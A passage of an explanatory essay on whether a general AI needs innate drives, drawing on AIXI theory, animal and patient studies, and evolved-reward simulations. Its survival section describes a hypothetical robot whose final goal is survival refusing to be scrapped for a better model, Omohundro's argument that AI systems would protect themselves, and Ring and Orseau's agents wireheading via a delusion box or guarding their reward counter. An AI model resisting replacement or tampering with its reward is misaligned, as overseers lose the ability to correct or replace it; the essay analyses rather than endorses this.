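The robots have the same algorithm, the same starting beliefs and the same house, but they disagree about both lamps. A thousand more days won't change this, since neither robot has any reason to look into the other room. This doesn't violate the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the robots never observed the same stream of data.

Unlimited computing power doesn't fix this. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict what follows from its own actions, but in general doesn't learn what would follow from actions it never takes. They also show that its starting beliefs can keep it from ever exploring. Their construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any computable way of behaving, such as always going to the pantry. In that case, the prior puts about 99% of its weight on a trap, an environment that is ordinary as long as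 the agent goes to the pantry but gives no reward ever again after the agent first goes anywhere else. The other 1% or so is spread over the ordinary possibilities.

While the agent keeps going to the pantry, the trap and the ordinary possibilities predict the same observations, so its 99% belief in the trap never changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from entering the library, because it sees only about a 1% chance of receiving anything there. It therefore goes to the pantry for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if the library would in fact give a reward of 1 every day. Two copies of AIXI with the same reward function could stay in different rooms forever because their priors differed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to environment classes that don't contain the agent's own mixture of hypotheses.

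Leike and Hutter designed these priors to cause trouble, and they call them unnatural. Their result shows that AIXI has no general guarantee of exploring enough, which is a much weaker claim than that a sensible learner would usually get stuck. Pure prediction of a computable sequence does have a guarantee, because changing the universal computer changes the bound on wrong predictions only by a constant. An agent of this kind also eventually performs as well as possible in one class of simple environments, where it can always get back to any situation, if it looks further and further ahead.

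Designers can also add exploration directly. Leike and Hutter cite BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible regardless of its prior, but which must sometimes take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They mention knowledge-seeking agents as a similar remedy. Each of these remedies makes the learner seek information. Cannell regarded the drive to learn as the most important drive, and his claim about shared beliefs is most plausible for agents that have it, but that drive is itself a built-in motivation.

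### Goals after the facts are in

If the two robots exchange their complete records every night, both soon have good estimates for both lamps, and their remaining disagreement shrinks toward zero as the shared record grows. The pantry robot still goes to the pantry the next morning, while the library robot goes to the library. Each may have worked out the other's reward rule exactly and can predict where the other will go. But the library robot's rule is just another fact about the house to the pantry robot, and knowing it doesn't earn the pantry robot any points at the library.

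New facts can change a robot's intermediate goals. If the records showed that a floorboard was about to give way, both robots would learn to avoid it. Armstrong similarly argues that most capable agents would benefit from more power, more intelligence and the ability to cooperate, whatever their final goals. So agents with different reward functions may share many learned values. But new facts don't change the reward function from which those values derive.

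Armstrong defends the general form of this claim, the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. He argues that one can pair any other measurable goal with a reward signal, and that methods like AIXI work with whatever signal they receive. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal, no training or evolution could produce an efficient agent that pursued it. This is a strong argument about which agents can exist, but it doesn't show which goals a particular way of building AI would tend to produce.

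Some philosophers think reasoning alone can lead agents to the same goals. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent is logically committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of other agents. If he was right, sufficiently intelligent agents might all discover this commitment, much as the two robots discovered the truth about the lamps. But Yudkowsky's toddler example indicates that an agent could accept Gewirth's proof and still act as before, unless it already had some process that turns moral conclusions into action. People seem to have such a process, though it works unreliably. An AI would have one only if its designers or its training had put it there.

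## What happens when reward or drive is taken away?

Cannell claims that most of an infant's learning has little to do with reward, and that most innate drives are optional. Experiments can test both claims by removing a reward or a drive and seeing what the animal can still do. Psychologists left the food out of a maze for rats, and geneticists removed dopamine from mice. In people, rare mutations and brain injuries have had similar effects.

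### Rats in a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett reported running hungry rats once a day through a maze with six junctions. At each junction one path led on and the other led to a dead end, and he counted the wrong turns. Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer errors. Other rats found no food there for six days and ate later in their home cages, and their errors barely fell. On the seventh day they found food at the end, and the next day their errors dropped almost to the level of the rats that had found food every day. Rats that first found food on the third day improved just as abruptly.

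Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 using a maze with 14 junctions. Some of their rats always found food, some never did, and some found it only from day 11. The third group's errors fell sharply on day 12, according to the results reproduced in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. These rats caught up with those that had always found food and then, according to *Tell me why*, ran the maze even faster. Tolman called this latent learning, learning that doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it.

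The kitchen robot's value rule can't easily explain such a sudden drop. That rule spreads value back only one place per run, so a rat using it would need about 14 rewarded runs before the food affected its choice at the first junction, but the late-fed rats had only one before the drop. A faster variant of the rule credits every place the animal passed through on the way to a reward, but it would also credit the dead ends the rat entered on the same run. It seems more likely that the rats had been building a world model all along and used it once the end of the maze was worth reaching.

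The model need not be a full map. A simpler candidate, the successor representation, stores how much time the animal can expect to spend in each other place soon after leaving the present one, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place is then:

V(s) = sum over all places s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the stored expectation and R(s′) is the reward at s′. Suppose a rat has learned from wandering that M from the first junction to the end of the maze is 0.3. If it then finds food worth 10 at the end, the value of the first junction becomes 3 at once. The rat can learn M without reward, but what it learns depends on how it moved about. This may help explain why some kinds of unrewarded experience are more useful than others. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment in which Karn and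 Munn let some rats explore a maze for five days, ending each trial at the empty spot where food would later appear, while other rats only got used to confinement. The kind of exposure significantly affected how the rats later learned with food.

Removing the food doesn't remove all reward, though. *Tell me why* attributes the slight improvement of the rats that were never fed in the maze to the small reward of getting out of it. Exploring may also be rewarding to a rat, and Blodgett's rats got a meal later in the day. Popular accounts often skip such complications. *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found persistent errors in their treatment of the subject.

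So Cannell can fairly claim that rats learn a maze's layout without a food reward, and that they learn far more than their behavior shows. But these were normal adult rats with all their drives. The experiments didn't test whether a rat with no motivation at all would learn the maze, and such a rat presumably wouldn't explore it.

### Mice without dopamine

Mice that lack dopamine come close to having no drive. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington engineered mice whose dopamine neurons can't make dopamine. Without treatment, they hardly move, and they starve to death even with tasty food in front of them. An injection of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, lets them move and eat for a few hours.

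In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) used these mice to separate "liking", "wanting" and learning, which usually occur together. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) defines "liking" as the pleasure a reward gives, "wanting" as the motivational pull it exerts, and learning as the associations and knowledge that let an animal predict it. A mouse that never moves can't find out where food is or show that it knows, so the experimenters gave some of the mice caffeine, which makes them move and eat without restoring dopamine, and trained them in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm.

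On caffeine, the mice chose an arm at random. When they happened to enter the arm with food, they ate all of it. The experimenters then gave the same mice L-dopa. On the first day with dopamine, the mice preferred the arm with food, so they must have learned its location during the training without dopamine.

| | How the maze measured it | Result without dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Does the mouse eat the food it finds? | Yes |
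| Wanting | Does it choose the food arm and go to the food quickly? | No, it chose at random and took about three times as long to approach the food |
| Learning | Does it prefer the food arm as soon as dopamine returns? | Yes |

Eating is a rough measure of liking, since a hungry animal might eat without much pleasure. The learning result is harder to dismiss. If dopamine carries the error signal for all reward learning, as one might conclude from Schultz's account, these mice should have learned nothing about the arms. Perhaps they learned from some other signal, or perhaps they learned what was where, much as Tolman's rats did. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a comment in the same journal issue, accepts that reward learning can occur without dopamine, at least in mutant mice given caffeine.

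The same laboratory soon found a task that the mice couldn't learn on caffeine. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, first gave the mice L-dopa and taught them that pressing either of two levers delivered a food pellet. Then they made only one lever work, marked it with blinking lights, and trained five mice on L-dopa and five on caffeine for 12 days. The L-dopa mice came to prefer the working lever, but the caffeine mice did not. When the caffeine mice switched to L-dopa for another 12 days, they learned the preference gradually, though somewhat faster than the first group had, so they may have learned something while on caffeine.

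Perhaps learning where food is differs from learning which action produces it, and only the second needs dopamine. The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that mice on caffeine found the pellet too late to connect it with pressing the lever. After a press, mice on L-dopa went straight to the food tray, usually within five seconds, while mice on caffeine wandered around the cage before coming across the pellet. If that delay was the problem, the missing drive impaired learning by changing what the mice experienced, just as the two robots with different rewards learned about different lamps. Caffeine may also have interfered with learning directly, for instance by making the mice anxious.

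These mice carried the mutation from conception but still grew up with periods of normal motivation. They needed regular L-dopa to survive, and each dose gave them several hours of ordinary seeking and eating. With dopamine restored, they learned the lever task as well as normal mice. The experiments therefore show what an animal can learn during a period without dopamine, but little about how an animal would develop if it never had any.

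### People who stop starting things

People can develop a condition that looks similar. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients who became profoundly inactive after toxic damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions, and they receive much of the brain's dopamine. The patients had normal intelligence and little or no trouble with movement itself, and they could act when someone prompted them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) adds that patients with this syndrome typically feel that their minds are empty when nobody is stimulating them.

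*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) describes some cases. A 64-year-old retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike with as much apparent satisfaction as his favourites. A 60-year-old professor, who had often started work at three in the morning, would sit silently in front of his neurologist until asked a question, which he then answered appropriately. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he said nothing at all. He wasn't sad or bored, his memory was intact, and he could still do some of his teaching as a matter of routine. A 19-year-old woman lying under a beach umbrella got badly sunburned because she didn't move as the shade shifted.

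The professor knew a great deal and could reason about it, so knowledge and intelligence don't produce action by themselves. But his thinking was also impaired. He did very badly on a card-sorting test in which the examiner says only "right" or "wrong" and the patient has to work out the rule. After 50 trials he hadn't found the first rule. The test makes several demands, and one patient's score can't show which of them caused his trouble. Still, it is suggestive that a man with a good memory and high intelligence struggled with a task that depended on using feedback.

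The patients seem to have lost the link between evaluating something and acting on the evaluation. *Disconnecting force from money* describes a test with 13 patients who had the syndrome and 13 unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine in part of the basal ganglia. Everyone squeezed a hand grip. In one task the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze, and in another a harder squeeze won more money. The two groups followed the instructions equally well, and the sums on offer had a similar effect on the slight sweating that accompanies emotion. But the patients with auto-activation deficit didn't adjust their grip to the amount of money, while the Parkinson's patients did.

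So the reward still registered in their bodies but no longer influenced what they did. Yudkowsky used "fuzzle" to describe this gap between labelling an action and having a process that carries it out. The police officer's indifference to what he ate suggests that in some patients the damage also affects evaluation itself. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006) allows for such variation by distinguishing three causes of apathy: a broken link between emotion and behaviour, difficulty in planning, and a failure to activate thoughts and actions from within. It classes the last as the most severe.

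Drive can also recover while planning stays impaired. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes a kitchen aide who lost all initiative at 26, after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. L-dopa didn't help, perhaps because his injury had destroyed tissue that dopamine acts on. Three years later he was choosing films and going shopping on his own, and he reported having dreams again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the examination at 15 months, but his trouble with planning had hardly changed. The researchers linked this difference to the location of the damage, which had largely spared the lower part of the striatum, a region involved in motivation. However, they studied only one patient, and his injury was widespread.

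All of these people fell ill after years of wanting things, so we can learn very little from their cases about Cannell's claim that drives are optional. Suppose a kitchen robot has learned a value of 5 for the doorway, and an engineer then deletes the charger reward. With the same learning rate as before, each unrewarded run onto the charger halves that value, to 2.5 and then 1.25. If the engineer also turns off learning, the value stays at 5. In either case the robot will keep going to the charger for a while, and an observer who saw it only then might conclude that it had never needed the reward. Someone could draw the same mistaken conclusion from the professor's lectures.

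### Growing up without pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain provide a better test, because they lack an innate drive from the start. In one form, both copies of the gene SCN9A fail, so pain-sensing nerves can't pass on their signals. In 2006, James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and their colleagues traced this form through three families from northern Pakistan. The six affected people they examined could feel touch, warmth and pressure but had never felt pain. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in their first four years, and most had had broken bones or bone infections. Parents and teachers considered them normally intelligent. The boy who first drew attention to the condition used to put knives through his arms in street performances. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof while playing with friends.

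Cannell could correctly point out that these children learned to speak, think and make friends without one of the strongest drives evolution has produced. Pain seems unnecessary for general intelligence, at least in a child who has the other human drives and a family to look after them. It is much more necessary for avoiding injury. Parents can teach children that stoves are dangerous, but pain also prompts many small corrections that nobody thinks to teach.

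The psychologist Ronald Melzack described a student at McGill University, known as Miss C., who was highly intelligent and had never felt pain. As a child she burned herself severely by kneeling on a hot radiator to look out of a window. As an adult she knew about her condition and had good medical care, but she developed serious damage in her knees, hips and spine. Her doctors attributed it to the fact that she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep, which other people do because of slight discomfort. She died at 29 of infections that followed.

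The surgeon Paul Brand tried to replace pain with warning signals in leprosy patients, who lose feeling in their hands and feet. His team put pressure sensors in gloves and shoes and connected them to a warning sound, but patients who heard it often carried on. The team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling, and patients who wanted to finish a job switched it off. Brand concluded that the signal had to hurt and had to be out of the patient's control. His patients differ from children like those in Pakistan because they had once felt pain, but even after years of that experience, knowing about damage didn't reliably make them stop.

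### Knowing which choice is better

Other patients keep their basic drives and plenty of initiative but make disastrous choices. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot, who had a tumour removed from behind his forehead and lost part of his frontal lobes. Elliot still scored well on tests of intelligence, memory and moral judgement. When Damasio's group gave him a social problem, he could list many responses and predict their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know which to choose. He lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He also felt little when he looked at pictures that he knew would once have upset him.

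In his somatic marker hypothesis, Damasio proposed that past outcomes leave bodily feelings that mark an option as good or bad when it comes up again. These markers work roughly like a learned value function. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player turns over 100 cards from four decks. Each card from the two bad decks pays $100, but every ten cards bring $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. Each card from the two good decks pays only $50, but every ten cards bring $250 in penalties, for a net gain of $250.

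Healthy players gradually moved to the good decks. Patients with damage like Elliot's, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to the bad ones. In a 1997 version of the task, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. The patients did not. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose them, which suggests that they had correct beliefs about the outcomes but lacked something needed to act on them.

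Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned part of this in 2004. They gave the task to 20 healthy people and asked them much more detailed questions about each deck as they played. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choice. The earlier, vaguer questions had probably missed this knowledge. The task therefore gives little support to the idea that bodily signals guide people before they know anything consciously.

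Maia and McClelland also suggested another explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks pay more and have no penalties in the first few cards, so a player has to give up an early preference for them. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the decks so that the large losses came early. Patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people. They seem to have been able to learn from losses but had difficulty revising a value they had already learned. That is a narrower defect than having no values to guide them, though it could still cause serious financial harm. It also doesn't explain why three patients understood the decks and still chose badly, but three is a very small number.

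Elliot had normal emotions for decades before his tumour, and his answers on moral questions may have relied on what he learned then. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and their colleagues reported on two young adults who had suffered frontal damage much earlier in life. A car had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a frontal tumour from the other at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings developed normally. As adults they lied, stole and neglected their own children with little guilt, behaviour that resembled psychopathy.

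They also differed from Elliot in how they reasoned. Patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood usually remember the social and moral rules they fail to follow. These two did badly even on hypothetical questions about right and wrong, and tended to answer in terms of avoiding punishment. Growing up with the damage seems to have kept them from learning the rules, although their parents had taught them the same way as their other children. Two cases can't establish this firmly, and the damage was to the cortex, so neither person lacked a single innate drive in the way that Miss C. lacked pain. But the cases seriously weaken the argument that adults like Elliot show moral knowledge doesn't need the brain's emotional systems, because an adult can keep knowledge that a child with similar damage may never acquire.

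## Is survival enough as the only goal?

Cannell suggested in 2010 that a general intelligence might need only the drive to survive, whereas children who never feel pain still have the other human drives.

He argued for survival partly because it was a simple goal. He noted that the environments researchers use to test AIXI give a reward at the very end for winning. He thought the real-world equivalent was winning in the very distant future, which an agent can do only if it still exists. He added that evolution favors a drive to survive, and argued that almost any way of rating outcomes ends up favoring survival as its time horizon stretches toward infinity.

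To illustrate the argument about horizons, suppose the kitchen robot washes 10 plates a day and has a 1% chance each day of breaking down permanently. It could spend one day on maintenance that halves this risk. If only today's plates count, maintenance loses 10 plates and gains nothing. Over an unlimited future, the robot can expect about 100 working days without maintenance and about 200 with it, so the lost day yields roughly 1,000 extra plates. The same calculation would favor maintenance if the robot were rewarded for smashing plates instead of washing them.

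James objected that a superintelligence that valued only its own survival was obviously not what anyone wanted. Cannell didn't find this obvious, but said he wasn't recommending such a machine, only pointing out that it is the simplest kind and that evolution pushes toward it. Even if James is right about the danger, Cannell could still be right that such an agent would learn well.

### Three kinds of survivor

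The plate-washing robot takes care of itself only so that it can keep washing plates. On an ordinary day, nobody could distinguish it from a robot whose final goal is survival. But if its owner offers to scrap it and buy a model that washes 20 plates a day, the plate-washing robot should agree, whereas a robot whose final goal is survival would refuse.

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would protect themselves, because a system that no longer runs can't pursue any goal. One exception is a robot whose only goal is to deliver one plate by noon, which has no reason to keep running after that. But even where Omohundro is right, his argument doesn't support survival as the only goal. A robot that maintains itself so it can deliver future plates loses that reason for maintenance if it no longer values delivering them.

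Cannell later described human survival as this kind of derived goal in another online discussion. He wrote that the typical human goal of avoiding death is mostly learned, since nobody is born with a concept of death. He thought people are born with a general motive to keep their options open, which makes death look terrible as soon as they understand it. The person he was arguing with accepted the correction and offered bodily injury as a better example, because people have an innate drive to avoid pain. Cannell's view had changed considerably since 2010. If his later view is correct, survival isn't the one value that evolution built into people.

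Survival can also act purely as a filter. If 100 robots with random wiring were let loose in a house, a few might happen to roll toward the charger when their batteries ran low, and after a month only those few would still be running. None of them would have a goal of surviving, or perhaps any goal at all. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) study something like this in large simulated ecologies. Their agents have no explicit rewards or learning objectives. The agents change over the generations only through reproduction, mutation and natural selection, while their actions reshape their environment.

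Selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always the same as survival. Pacific salmon, for example, spawn once and die. James also doubted that selection would affect a single dominant AI, which would have no competitors and could keep its values fixed. Cannell answered that nothing is immune to selection, and he expected many competing AIs anyway. Even if Cannell is right, selection only removes agents that have already failed, so it can't help a new agent decide what to do next.

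Some philosophers tie agency more closely to self-maintenance. According to *The Value Alignment Problem*, a fully autonomous AI would have to be an autopoietic system, one that continually produces and maintains itself, and would therefore have purposes of its own. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false for such systems. This conclusion depends heavily on what "fully autonomous" means. A robot that plans and washes plates but doesn't maintain itself would not meet the definition, though most people would still call it an agent. The paper also suggests that building tools for particular tasks would be safer and just as effective.

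### An agent that only protects its code

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, defined an agent for which survival really is the final goal. They started from AIXI and changed two things. The agent's code is now part of the environment, which can read it and rewrite it. The agent also controls a "delusion box", a device that can alter its inputs before they reach its sensors. The survival agent scores each step t as follows:

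u(t) = 1 if the agent's code at step t is identical to its original code, and 0 otherwise

An agent whose only goal is survival chooses the action with the highest expected total over a fixed number of future steps. Knowing about dangers helps it avoid them, so it has some reason to learn about the world, but only as far as exploring seems safe.

Ring and Orseau asked what various agents would do with the delusion box. A reinforcement learner simply programs it to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If P is the agent's probability that it has such a box, and r̄ is the average reward it expects without using it, it will start using the box no later than when:

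P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 would give in by the time it is 67% sure. One that expects 0.9 might hold out until it is 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

The survival agent has little use for the box, because falsified inputs do nothing to protect its code and true ones help it notice threats. Ring and Orseau regard this as intuitively clear but don't prove it. They mention an exception in which the environment rewrites any agent that fails to use the box, so the survival agent will use it.

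The two agents become much more alike once the reinforcement learner can also die. Its reward is fixed at 1, but it could lose that reward if the environment rewrites its code, because the new program may stop setting the reward to 1. Ring and Orseau show that the two agents behave identically if the agent already knows its environment fully, true information about the world still gets past the box, and the only possible replacement for its code is a "simpleton" program that sets the reward to 0. Under these conditions, the reward equals 1 exactly when the code is intact. A robot built to wash plates could therefore end up protecting its reward counter instead.

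| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward signal | Sets the reward to 1, keeps watching the world, and protects its code |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Gives itself those observations, perhaps after finding somewhere safe |
| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next input | Gives itself a predictable input and stops seeing the world |
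| Knowledge-seeker | What it can rule out about the world | Avoids relying on it, because its own made-up inputs teach it nothing |
| Survival agent | Steps with its original code intact | Ignores it, unless using it is necessary for safety |

Cannell speculated that long-term survival might be equivalent to maximising accurate knowledge. Ring and Orseau's argument counts against this. The knowledge-seeker must stay intact to learn, but an agent can survive in an empty room without learning anything. They also argue that the survival agent can stop exploring permanently, much as the agent with the dogmatic prior did, once it assigns a high enough probability to a certain action temporarily deleting its code.

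The collapse into survival may be avoidable. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes that an agent should calculate utility from its model of the world instead of its raw inputs. A person who cares about their health and relationships has no reason to want false signals about them. This approach requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that agents with bad models have simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. A survival agent also needs an accurate model, because it can act on its goal of staying intact only after it has learned what would damage it.

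Even defining survival is difficult. In Ring and Orseau's model, the program stays the same and whatever the agent learns goes into its record of past observations. But in a neural network, learning changes the stored numbers. If those numbers count as part of the code, the kitchen robot partly dies whenever it learns something about cups. If the engineer leaves them out of the definition, the robot would still count as surviving after someone scrambled them all, so it would have no reason to object. Someone has to specify which changes the agent can undergo and still count as the same agent.

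### Twenty choices to a meal

Suppose an animal has to make 20 yes-or-no choices correctly to get food, and starves if it makes any mistake. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations, so an animal that chooses at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting the food. Each failure rules out one combination, but the animal dies before it can use this information. Now suppose a smell gets stronger after each correct choice. The animal can then correct each mistake as it goes, so it needs about 30 tries on average and at most 40.

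Counting survival as a reward doesn't fix this. Give the kitchen robot a reward of 1 for every step it exists, and keep γ at 0.9. With enough experience, the value of every place approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. From then on, the error in the robot's update rule is:

1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0

The sink, the doorway and the charger all have a value of 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. These values stay the same until the battery runs out, and then the robot can no longer learn. Engineers could recharge it and preserve its memory, and after running out of power enough times, it would learn to keep its battery charged. Game-playing programs learn this way from thousands of lost games, but an animal can't learn from its own death.

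An agent with a good world model could foresee starvation without experiencing it. But it would have to survive long enough to build the model, without any signal of which parts of the world are urgent.

The example of 20 choices comes from a simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Each creature was a network with 20 possible connections, and only one setting of all 20 was any good. Its genes fixed some connections as present or absent and left others open to learning. Each creature got 1,000 random guesses at its open connections during its lifetime, and those that found the right setting sooner had more offspring. A creature with 10 connections correctly fixed and 10 open has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each guess, or about a 62% chance of succeeding within its lifetime. Evolution never found the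 right setting without learning, but with learning it eventually produced creatures that had all 20 connections correct from birth.

Learning helped enormously in the simulation, even though it was only guessing. However, the creatures were assumed to recognise the right setting when they found it. Without this ability, they would have kept guessing and lost the solution on the next try. The simulation therefore relies on a built-in detector of success as well as selection.

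Researchers who simulate evolution have made this point directly. *Learning and evolution* observes that an animal's senses give it a huge amount of feedback throughout its life, but that this feedback only very indirectly indicates how well the animal is doing. Evolution may solve this problem by turning some sensations into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can make behavior more adaptive only if the learning mechanism includes an innate evaluation of how actions affect reproductive fitness. Their main example is pain. They think this "motivation system" has to evolve along with the behavior it evaluates. James told Cannell something similar, but about what an animal comes to want rather than how well it learns.

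### Creatures that inherited their goals

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether evolution could produce such a signal without anyone specifying what it should reward, so that learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They put simulated creatures on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. A creature died if it ran out of energy or a predator caught it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy.

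Each creature had two neural networks. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's current situation was, including what it could see and how much energy it had. This network was in effect an inherited reward function, and it stayed fixed for life. The action network chose which way to move. After each move, the creature compared its new score with the previous one and adjusted the action network so that moves that raised the score became more likely.

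The researchers did not specify that food was good or predators were bad. A creature with a mutation that made it rate predators highly learned to approach them and left few descendants. Survival therefore influenced which goals the creatures inherited, although it was not one of those goals.

Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Those with learning alone came close, according to Mitchell and Forrest, while those with evolution alone did far worse. The small gap between the first two results suggests that learning mattered most in this world, even when evolution wasn't improving the goals the creatures learned from.

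In the early generations of Ackley and Littman's runs, creatures had similar genes for rating nearby food as good, while their genes for how to act varied. Later the pattern reversed, and creatures tended to approach food from birth while their ratings of it began to vary. Ackley and Littman concluded that the innate goal was essential while each creature had to learn to approach food, and mattered less once the behavior was innate. A drive can therefore disappear because a reflex has replaced it, rather than because learning has taken over its role. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analyzed this effect or measured its strength.

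### The best reward is not the goal itself

Fitness in Ackley and Littman's world emerged from everything that happened, so it is hard to say which goals were best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set up a cleaner test. They gave an ordinary reinforcement learner many different reward functions and measured its fitness under each one. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average fitness over a range of environments:

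r* = the reward function r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is the history of everything that happens to an agent learning from r in one environment, and F is a fitness function that the experimenters choose. The agent receives r but never F.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another, and these corners varied between environments. The agent gained a point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended on hunger and thirst, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

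The obvious choice is to reward the agent only when it gains fitness, which here means when it isn't hungry. This did very poorly. Many other reward functions did better, and the best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst carries a small extra penalty of 0.04. Drinking removed that penalty at once, even before the agent ate, and the agent learned to run back and forth between water and food. Evolution would have given this creature a separate thirst drive, even though only food counted toward its fitness.

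A second experiment produced something like play. Food was inside boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain any fitness during the first half. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalised the agent slightly less for a box that was just opening than for a closed one. With this reward, the agent practised opening boxes during the first half and could eat as soon as food appeared, whereas agents rewarded only for fitness had to start learning at that point.

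Both experiments are evidence against using survival as the only objective. Even a reward that measured fitness directly and came with every meal produced worse learning than one that included extra drives. A reward for staying alive would have been even less informative.

### Why weaker learners need more help

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) then looked at why this happens. They separate the designer's goal from the reward the agent receives. They conjecture that an agent without limits would do as well as possible if it received the designer's goal as its reward. A limited agent may do better with a different reward that makes up for its limits.

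One test of this used a simulated bird in a maze of three corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different one. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could plan only a limited number of moves ahead, and the worm was sometimes eight moves away. If the bird planned fewer than eight moves ahead, sometimes none of its plans reached the worm, and it then chose at random.

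Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird hadn't done recently:

bonus = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0.5 if that was two steps ago and 0.99 if it was 100 steps ago. The researchers searched for the best mixture of this bonus and the reward for worms. The bonus helped most when the bird could plan a moderate number of moves ahead. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two moves further ahead. Once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, the bonus added nothing.

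The effect was larger when the bird couldn't see the worm until it was standing on it. The bird could now plan as far ahead as it liked, but it had no memory of which corridors it had already searched. These are the average numbers of worms per 10,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded only for worms | Fewer than 1 |
| Rewarded for worms and for doing something it hasn't done recently | 745 |
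| Keeps track of which corridors it has searched | 1,153 |

A bird rewarded only for what the designer wanted did much worse than one that moved at random. In the best mixture, worms had only about a seventh of the weight of the bonus. The bonus also has to last for the bird's whole life, because there is always another worm in an unknown place.

These results help reconcile Cannell's argument with the evidence from animals. AIXI can consider every possible future, so a single distant goal might be enough to guide it, but a creature that sees only a few steps ahead needs rewards along the way. If the conjecture is right, less limited learners could manage with fewer drives, which is encouraging for Cannell's view of AI.

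The evidence is mixed on how exact these drives must be. In the food and water experiment, only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the rewards that ignored thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent drank so much that it rarely ate. James would have expected this. But in another bird experiment, rough values were good enough. Two squares in the middle of the maze looked identical to the bird, and a bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. It ate about 138 worms per 10,000 steps. The best reward penalised situations the bird predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round and ate about 895. The researchers then rounded the weights and used the same reward in a different maze, where a giant fan blew the bird backward. It still ate about 801 worms, out of a possible 826 or so.

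All of these worlds are tiny, and in each one the researchers chose in advance which features a reward could depend on. The experiments show that extra drives can help a limited learner, but not how many drives a person or an AGI would need.

### Hunger as a distance

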